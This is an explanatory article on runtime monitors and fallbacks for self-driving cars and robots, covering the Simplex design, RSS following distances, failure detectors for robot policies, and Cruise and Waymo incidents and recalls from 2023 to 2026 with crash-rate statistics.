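Even a well-trained planner will sometimes choose a bad action. Engineers therefore add a monitor that checks for problems while the system runs. When it finds one, it may switch to a simpler controller, start a fallback manoeuvre (a pre-arranged action such as stopping or pulling over) or hand control to a remote human operator.

### The Simplex design

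A Simplex system has two controllers and a decision module that picks one in every control cycle. The complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can verify, normally runs the system. The backup is simple enough for engineers to prove that it works. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits, and recoverable if the backup can keep the system in recoverable states from then on. A car heading towards a wall at 10 m/s from one metre away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the backup can't stop the car in time.

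If R is the set of recoverable states, x is the present state and f(x, u) is the state one cycle after command u, the switching condition is

use the complex planner's command u if f(x, u) is in R; otherwise use the backup

A system that starts in R then stays there, because either the planner's command keeps it in R or the backup does.

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary lorry at 10 m/s. The car's backup system brakes at 4 m/s², so the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. The decision module runs ten times a second, and the planner requests acceleration at 2 m/s². One cycle later the car would be a metre closer, travelling at 10.2 m/s and needing 13 metres to stop, so the module should reject the command if the gap is below 14 metres. It could still accept gentle braking at 1 m/s² down to a gap of about 13.2 metres.

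In the Tempe crash, the car was no longer in a recoverable state by the time Uber's software detected an emergency. But a Simplex monitor would have switched to the backup controller earlier only if it had predicted that the pedestrian would be in the car's path.

The module also needs a rule for switching back to the main controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) makes it wait until the system has settled under the backup. Without this wait, control could switch repeatedly between the main controller and the backup.

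Working out R is the hard part. If engineers make it too large, the backup takes over too late, and if they make it too small, the backup keeps interrupting a planner that was working properly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes alternatives that check each proposed sequence of commands as the system runs and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long.

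*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design's guarantee covers only faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash also stops the backup or the decision module, nothing protects the vehicle.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a road, the recoverable states depend on what other drivers might do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed a set of rules for this in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its minimum distance behind another car is

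d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B), or zero if that is negative

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a, and it then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. When the gap falls below that, the rear car has to brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again.

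The result depends heavily on b. If worn brakes can manage only 3 m/s², the minimum rises to 59 metres, while a developer who assumes 8 m/s² gets 13 metres. Readers therefore need the assumed values to judge a claim that a car follows RSS. The rules are also designed to keep a car from causing crashes, not to prevent every crash. If the front car hits a wall, it stops much faster than 8 m/s², and the minimum distance may be too short for the car behind to stop in time.

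### Signs that a learned planner is failing

Nobody can write a formula like this for a robot unfolding a cloth, so monitors for learned planners rely on indirect signs of failure.

Disagreement among models is one such sign. Engineers train several copies of a policy from different random starting weights. The copies tend to agree in situations that were common in the training data and to diverge elsewhere. They can also diverge when more than one action is safe, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the action is correct, because the copies may all have learned the same shortcut from the same recordings, such as braking when a dashboard light comes on.

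Five large networks also need five times the computation of one. Sampling several actions from one model and measuring their spread takes less computation. *SAFE* (2025), a NeurIPS paper on failure detection for vision-language-action models (VLAs), reports that drawing ten samples instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

Other monitors detect unfamiliar inputs. They store the network's internal features from successful runs and raise an alarm when the current features are far from all of them. This method needs no recorded failures, but it can raise false alarms, because a general-purpose robot will often meet new objects and handle them well.

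The detector in *SAFE* learns from past failures as well as successes:

1. Researchers run the VLA many times and label each run a success or a failure.
2. At each step τ, they take the feature vector e_τ from the network's last layer, just before it becomes an action. A small network g and a squashing function σ turn it into a number between 0 and 1.
3. The failure score at time t is the running total s_t = Σ σ(g(e_τ)). Training pushes it up in failed runs and down in successful ones.
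4. The robot raises an alarm when s_t exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from successful runs, so that at most a chosen share α of similar successful runs should trigger an alarm.

This adds less than a millisecond per step. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability, in percent, that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scores would give 50%.

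| Method | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (the version described above) | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| Distance to stored features | 81.3 | 73.9 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| Learned model of familiar features | 79.7 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| Spread of ten sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 | not tested | not tested |
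| Mismatch between consecutive plans | 74.2 | 73.7 | 45.2 | 38.0 |

The real robot attempted 13 tasks, three of which the researchers held back to serve as new tasks. In this test, SAFE's score of 64 is only modestly better than guessing, and its lead over the distance method is smaller than the variation between choices of held-back tasks. The two methods based on familiar features also had access to failed runs here, so the table doesn't show how well unfamiliarity works by itself.

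On new tasks, SAFE's false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen α on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. The threshold came from other tasks, so its guarantee no longer held, for the same reason that conformal margins lose theirs when the pedestrians change.

Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot fails 100 of 1,000 tasks, and its detector catches 80% of failures but also goes off in 15% of successes. That gives 80 correct alarms and 135 false ones.

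*VLA-FAIL* (2026) introduces a detector that needs no failure data, which matters when collecting such data would be too dangerous. It combines feature distance with a check that consecutive plans agree, and reportedly often beats detectors that need much more computation. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) introduces a detector whose bounds on missed failures and false alarms held on new tasks in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for competing detectors. The detector also predicts the type of failure, which could help a robot choose its response.

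An accurate alarm is useless if it stops a robot arm only after a cup has slipped off the table, and a false alarm that stops the arm halfway through pouring can cause a spill. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore argues for judging monitors together with the interventions they trigger. This seems right, and it applies to cars as much as to robot arms.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, matched its cars' fallbacks to the severity of the fault. A car with a harmless fault finished its shift. A car with a more serious fault returned to the depot or pulled over, and if the main driving system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane. A separate system chose the response to a collision based on what the car had hit, where the impact was on the car and how severe it seemed.

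On the night of October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why its car behaved as it did, and released a redacted version of the report (Cruise, 2024).

The Cruise car began braking only a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. To avoid her by braking, it would have had to start 0.78 seconds before impact, about when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

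What the car did next was avoidable. It braked to a stop within two seconds, with the pedestrian underneath. Then it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, because of a series of errors:

- Just before impact, the car's lidar (laser) sensors could see only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The collision software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact.
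- For a side impact, the prescribed response was to pull over to the outermost lane. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop.
- The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map marked the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop.

A wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but never tracked them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which triggered the fallback for vehicle faults.

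The system was wrong about where the pedestrian was, and better object recognition alone would not have fixed this. The collision software treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so its response didn't depend on recognising her as one.

The plan to pull over relied on the assumptions that the impact location and the map were right and that nobody was under the car. Pulling over is sensible after many crashes, since a stationary car in traffic can cause another. Cruise's cars pulled over after many collisions, according to its recall filing with NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator. But moving with a person underneath can kill them, which is far worse than blocking a lane unnecessarily. A car that has hit someone should therefore stay where it is until something more reliable than its own impact estimate shows that the way is clear. According to the NTSB, a Waymo robotaxi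 that struck a child in Santa Monica, California, stopped in its lane almost immediately. It pulled over later, on directions from a remote worker, after the child had walked to the kerb.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025), a power failure put out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on (Fortune, *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout*, 2025). Some blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended its service until the following evening.

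The cars had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would occasionally send a remote worker a request to confirm its choice first. With so many signals out at once, these requests spiked and formed a backlog. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

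Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and says they worked in smaller outages. But a check that makes each car safer can stop the whole fleet if every car needs it at once. In Simplex terms, waiting for a person is a backup that works only while someone is free to answer, and nobody had shown that someone would be free in a citywide outage.

This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures for requests, waiting times or staff. It also doesn't show how much of the trouble came from the backlog and how much from the gridlock that the dark signals would have caused anyway. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article on a news aggregator, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. It cites no source for either figure, so both need confirmation.

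Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. Remote workers who deal with each car separately may not be able to do that.

Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars when there is a regional power cut, so that they can cross dark traffic signals more decisively. This should reduce requests for remote help. It also removes a human check, and the company has not published how often that check had prevented a mistake.

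### A wrong answer from a remote worker

Remote workers make mistakes too. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one such mistake in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

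The car initially made the right decision, then asked for help and made a worse one because of the answer it received. This happened a month after Waymo recalled its cars to stop them from passing school buses. The NTSB hasn't yet said what the worker could see or why the answer was wrong.

Asking a remote worker for help reduces errors only when the worker is more likely to be right than the software. Suppose remote workers misjudge 2% of the scenes they are asked about. Asking about 1,000 scenes then prevents 80 errors if the software's own best guess would be wrong 10% of the time, but adds 10 errors if it would be wrong only 1% of the time.

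Wrong answers also differ in how much harm they can do. A wrong "yes" would have kept the Austin car waiting a little longer, but a wrong "no" could have led it to hit a child. Waymo could require a second worker to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If two workers each had a 2% error rate and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 2,500 questions. In practice, both might misread the same blurred image. A second check also takes more staff time, which ran short in San Francisco. It would make sense to reserve these checks for the few questions where a wrong answer could kill someone, and let the cars handle dark signals themselves.

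### When stopping is safe

A stop is safe if the machine can stay where it is until help arrives. A robot arm can usually hold still, unless it is holding a pan over a flame. A car can wait on a quiet street, but not on a railway crossing or in the path of a fire engine. On a motorway, a driver who approaches at 30 m/s, reacts in two seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 135 metres to stop, so a car that halts just beyond a bend is in serious danger of being hit. An aircraft can't stop in flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of an automatic ground-collision avoidance system whose backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

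Whether a stop is safe also depends on how many other vehicles are stopping. Traffic can drive around one stationary robotaxi, but a hundred can block the streets that recovery crews need.

The demand for remote help changes in the same way. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs help about once an hour, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. The fleet then averages about 17 requests a minute, which keeps eight or nine workers busy. If the requests are independent, the number in a given minute typically differs from the average by about four. Doubling the fleet doubles the average but raises this variation only to about six, so larger fleets need proportionally fewer spare workers.

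A power cut removes that advantage, because the requests have a common cause. Suppose 300 of the cars are in the blacked-out area and each needs help again after every five minutes of driving. Demand rises to about 72 requests a minute, which would take 36 workers to handle. Twenty workers would be more than enough on a normal day, but here the delay grows until each request takes about five minutes and roughly 200 cars are standing still at any moment. A fleet twice the size would have twice as many cars in the affected area, so the extra demand would double.

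Companies can hire enough remote staff for peak demand, or they can make the cars need less help during an event that affects many of them. The second is probably more dependable, since some events could cut off remote help. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could bring down the mobile network along with the traffic lights, and the cars would have to get out of the way without remote help.

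## Robotaxi planning failures on public roads, 2025-2026

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five safety recalls over its robotaxis' driving decisions. Cars had passed stopped school buses, driven into floodwater, entered closed freeway lanes, and pulled away after a police officer had stopped them. The filings are unusually detailed evidence of planning failures in a working fleet, though Waymo wrote them and they leave a lot out.

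A robotaxi recall doesn't necessarily take cars off the road. US law requires a manufacturer to notify NHTSA of a safety-related defect even after fixing it, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. That 2025 recall covered 1,212 Waymo cars that could hit chains and gates, although the company had updated them all by the end of 2024.

### School buses

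On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 and describes it in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

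Waymo gave its explanation on December 10 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software includes features that keep a car from obstructing "priority vehicles", such as public buses and school buses. These normally help when, for instance, a car is blocking a bus that is trying to pull out. But while a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could calculate that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

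According to Waymo, the problem began with a software release dated August 20 that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes mistook a waiting car for an obstruction.

A new predictor can reverse a planner's decision even if the planner's rules stay the same. In an invented example, a planner assigns a penalty of 8 to driving past a stopped school bus. The penalty for waiting is 10 times the probability that the car is obstructing the bus. If the predictor puts that probability at 30%, the penalty for waiting is 3 and the car stays where it is. If a new predictor puts it at 90%, the penalty for waiting is 9 and the car drives on. Waymo hasn't disclosed how its planner weighs such rules, so the real calculation may be quite different.

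Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while investigating a rise in the number of its cars passing school buses. The company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. With the new software, getting out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

School districts reported more cases of Waymo cars failing to stop for school buses. Atlanta's district had reported six since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The August release can't have caused any that happened before it reached the cars. Austin's district reported 19 since the start of the school year, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.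 The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025).

### Did the school-bus fix work?

In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the company believed the updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. But Austin school officials reported at least five violations after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

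NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles on November 6, 2026, to find out whether the fix was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

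Both statements can be true. The later incidents may have happened mostly before March, or some may not have led to a citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks. As an invented example, if there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 36 weeks of school, 60% would have come after the fix, but the weekly average would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. The real total is hidden in the public version of NHTSA's document, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

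A proper comparison would also need the number of times Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus before and after the fix. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of such encounters for every vehicle, but the recall filing doesn't include it.

Some later incidents had a different cause. In the Austin case of January 12, the car stopped correctly and drove on only after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Changing the priority of two driving rules wouldn't have prevented that. So the fix may have corrected the fault that Waymo described, even though it didn't end the problem.

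### Flooded lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed but kept going. The water swept it into a creek, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to its description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car may slow but not stop on higher-speed roads when it detects a flooded lane that it may be unable to cross.

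The software had detected the hazard, so this looks more like a planning failure than a perception failure. But the software had only established that the water might be too deep, and a reliable measure of depth might have led to a different decision. Waymo doesn't explain why the car slowed instead of stopping. Since the defect is limited to faster roads, engineers may have worried about cars stopping in fast traffic.

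Slowing down is a good compromise when it gives a planner time to gather more information. A delivery robot can approach a pedestrian slowly, detect which way they turn and still stop. But approaching muddy water slowly may give a car very little information about its depth. At the edge, the car may still be unable to distinguish a puddle, which it can drive through slowly, from a flood, where it has to stop or turn round.

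On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive, using weather limits and map changes, to keep them off faster roads that might flood. This was an interim remedy, and NHTSA required an amended filing describing the final one. The first restrictions were apparently not enough, since CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

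### Freeway construction

Waymo's robotaxis began using freeways in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. In April 2026, six of them drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

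The company recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it says the defect arose because the vehicles wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

Those two faults need different repairs. Suppose a car swerves between cones into a closed lane to avoid a merging lorry. Better recognition could have kept the car out if the software had mistaken the closed lane for an open one, but not if it had recognised the closure and treated the lorry as the greater danger. Waymo doesn't name the other hazards or specify which fault affected which car. The Phoenix cases look more like recognition failures, because Waymo says those cars didn't recognise the signs.

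CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that passenger Elliot Slade told CBS San Francisco his car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. This suggests the software may not have recognised the work zone, but the account is one frightened passenger's recollection.

The 13 entries probably represent only a few distinct situations, since 12 of them happened on two days. Cars running the same software are likely to misjudge a closure in the same way, so one unusual arrangement of cones can affect every car that reaches it. Human drivers also make mistakes at roadworks, but their mistakes are less correlated.

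Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25. The update was meant to help cars recognize construction zones better, prioritize them more appropriately over other hazards, and slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and made more remote assistance available to cars that entered one.

### Closed lanes again in the autumn

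Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the company's later filing. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited one incident in which three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another in which a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break. In a traffic break, police slow or stop the traffic behind them.

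On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has dealt with the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

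On November 19, the company filed two more recalls. Each covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no related collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

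The second recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. On May 8, 2026, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at an intersection, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from the car. The intersection appeared clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies. Waymo finished installing a software fix on November 6.

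The officer's instruction still applied when the officer was out of sight, so a planner has to store it until the officer, or something else, cancels it. Uber's software in the Tempe crash had a similar weakness, because it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her.

### When two driving rules conflict

Several of these failures are easier to understand as conflicts between two reasonable rules. The table lists the rule the car apparently followed in each case and the one that should have taken priority. The entries for the flood and the officer are inferences from the car's behaviour.

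| Case | Rule the car apparently followed | Rule that should have come first | Did the software recognise the situation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | Don't obstruct a priority vehicle | Stay stopped for a school bus | Apparently, since cars had slowed or stopped |
| Flooded lane | Don't stop on a fast road | Don't enter water that may be too deep | It detected water, but not whether the car could cross |
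| Phoenix ramps, April | None stated | Stay out of closed roads | No, according to Waymo |
| Bay Area lanes, May | Avoid other freeway hazards | Stay out of closed lanes | Unclear |
| Officer's signal | Proceed when the intersection is clear | Obey the officer's last signal | At first, until traffic hid the officer |

In ordinary driving, the order of such rules hardly matters because they seldom conflict. A car blocking a bus should usually move. It should stay still if the bus is picking up children, but few encounters with buses involve this.

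Average test results can therefore hide a bad ordering. Suppose engineers test a planner on 10,000 encounters with buses, and the two rules conflict in only ten of them. Getting all ten wrong lowers the planner's overall success rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The engineers would have to report those ten cases separately to notice the problem.

A strict ranking prevents some of these errors. If staying stopped for a school bus always outranks making way, the car waits no matter how high the predicted probability that it is in the way. But that ranking can be wrong if an ambulance is stuck behind the car, or if the bus driver waves the car past because the stop arm is broken. Engineers then have to write exceptions, and each exception is another rule the planner can misapply.

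The evidence for this explanation is strongest in the school bus cases, where Waymo explicitly describes the conflict. In the Bay Area construction zone cases, it is one of two possible causes. A conflict seems likely in the flood case, but Waymo doesn't confirm it. The collision at the police-controlled intersection looks more like a memory failure than a priority conflict, and the Phoenix cases may not have involved priorities.

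### Separating perception from planning

The field for the cause of the defect on NHTSA's recall form is blank in all three of Waymo's filings on school buses, floods and freeway construction. Waymo's explanations appear only in the description of the defect, which is usually too brief to distinguish a perception failure from a planning failure.

Waymo could distinguish planning faults from recognition faults by replaying a recorded incident in simulation with the closed lane correctly marked in the planner's input. If the simulated car still enters the lane, the planner has a fault. If it stays out, the original problem was probably in recognition. Waymo would need to repeat this for every incident, because the 13 spring entries may not share a cause.

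In its information request, NHTSA asked Waymo for this kind of evidence about the school bus incidents, including video of each one alongside the car's planned path and the paths it had predicted for other road users. Where that didn't fully explain the car's behaviour, NHTSA wanted more views of the perception and planning software's output. If even a few of these reconstructions were published, outsiders would learn more from them than from another general description of a defect.

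Sometimes neither component is clearly at fault. In the school-bus case, the new prediction method may have been more accurate on average, and the rule about priority vehicles may have worked well with the old method. Engineers who tested the two separately could have missed the problem. This supports Sinha and colleagues' argument that engineers should judge the whole system as it runs. The side-by-side comparison that Lee and colleagues used on aircraft systems might have caught the problem before the release.

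### The limits of patches and map restrictions

A patch that reorders two rules resolves only the conflict between those two. A planner with 20 rules has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. Most will never conflict on the road, but engineers can't easily tell in advance which ones will. For example, we can infer little from Waymo's school-bus fix about how its cars would respond to a crossing guard who stands in front of an ambulance.

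Map restrictions work well for hazards that people know about beforehand. The construction zones in Phoenix were planned, so a map that listed every closure could have kept the cars out even if they couldn't read the signs. The map wouldn't help with a traffic break, which police can start anywhere. Weather limits have the same weakness. They can keep cars off low-lying roads during a storm, but a burst water main can flood a street in dry weather.

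Restrictions are still a sensible first response because they take effect quickly. Waymo imposed its flood limits on the day of the accident, whereas the freeway software came about a month after the May incidents. But a smaller operational design domain isn't evidence that the planner has improved, and the car will meet the same situations again once the restriction ends.

It is hard to judge the freeway patch from incident counts. The counts were similar in the spring (13 construction entries in 38 days) and the autumn (11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days), but the recalled fleet had grown by about 16%, Waymo had extended its freeway service to Miami and Austin, and freeway driving was restricted for part of the spring. The two counts may also use different definitions. Without the number of closures that the cars passed correctly, we can't calculate a failure rate for either period. The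 June update didn't prevent further entries, though, which was enough for the DMV to act.

Engineers could learn more by testing each patch on situations that resemble the original failure but weren't used to design the patch. To test a construction-zone patch, they might replace the cones with barrels, remove the signs, or put a police car across the lane. If the planner improves only on the original cone layout, the patch is probably too narrow.

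### Recalls at other companies

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 after one mispredicted another car's movement and collided with it in Las Vegas. It filed another recall in December 2025 because its robotaxis could cross the centre line near intersections. Waymo had recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024 over mistaken predictions about a towed vehicle, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*.

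Tesla's 2022 recall of nearly 54,000 cars is a clear example of a badly chosen rule. Tesla had deliberately programmed their driver-assistance software to let them roll slowly through a stop sign when no other road users appeared to be near. More recently, 58 incident reports led NHTSA to investigate the company's self-driving technology, according to BGR, and the agency opened an investigation of Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times. Opening an investigation doesn't mean NHTSA has found a defect, so these two investigations aren't directly comparable with Waymo's recalls.

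Much less is public about the causes of failures in Chinese robotaxi fleets. In August 2025, a Baidu robotaxi fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger inside. It is unclear whether its software failed to detect the barriers or detected them and planned a path past them anyway, the same ambiguity as in Waymo's "and/or". China does publish vehicle recalls. In September 2025, Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 cars because their highway driving assistance might not recognise, warn about or handle some extreme situations properly. But those cars had human drivers, and the recall description also doesn't separate perception failures from planning failures.

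The number of recalls is a poor way to rank these companies. Waymo runs a large driverless fleet under US reporting rules, so its failures have many chances to occur and become public. A company with fewer recalls may have a better planner, but it may also drive fewer miles, rely on human drivers to correct mistakes, or disclose less.

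## What fleet crash statistics can show about robustness

The recalls describe particular failures, but not how often Waymo's cars hurt people. Waymo publishes crash rates on a regularly updated safety page. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

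| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected for humans | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The crash counts follow from the published reductions. The intervals are calculated from those counts and allow only for chance variation in Waymo's crashes. Chance has little effect on the human rates, which come from billions of miles, but a mismatch between the Waymo and human data could have a larger effect.

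Peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers found a similar pattern over shorter distances. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the injury-crash rate was 80% below the human rate after 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. In the newest data, Waymo had 15 such crashes with injuries, against 404 expected for human drivers. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes (88 against 169).

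### Matching the roads and the reporting

Human drivers don't report many of their minor crashes, while robotaxi companies have had to report even light contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments.

The human crash rates come from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo then weights them by where its own cars drive. For example, if human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre, their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving in the centre, it should be compared with a human rate of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8. A fleet with a rate of 1 would be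 79% below that human rate, but would appear only 64% below it without the adjustment.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without that correction, the human injury rate in the table would be about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction about 74%. Waymo acknowledges that unreported crashes may be more common in some cities than others. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the correction, because Waymo didn't apply it to the airbag figures, which show the same 82% reduction.

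Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. Dividing the national number of crashes by national mileage would make human drivers look almost twice as safe, because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average.

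The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, since police records wouldn't list it as a crashed vehicle. An example is a collision between two cars behind a robotaxi that braked for no reason.

### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, dealt with unreported crashes differently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of self-driving crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. These judgements were subjective, but the true count would have to be more than three times as high to erase the difference. The study is a preprint, and its mileage figures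 come from Waymo.

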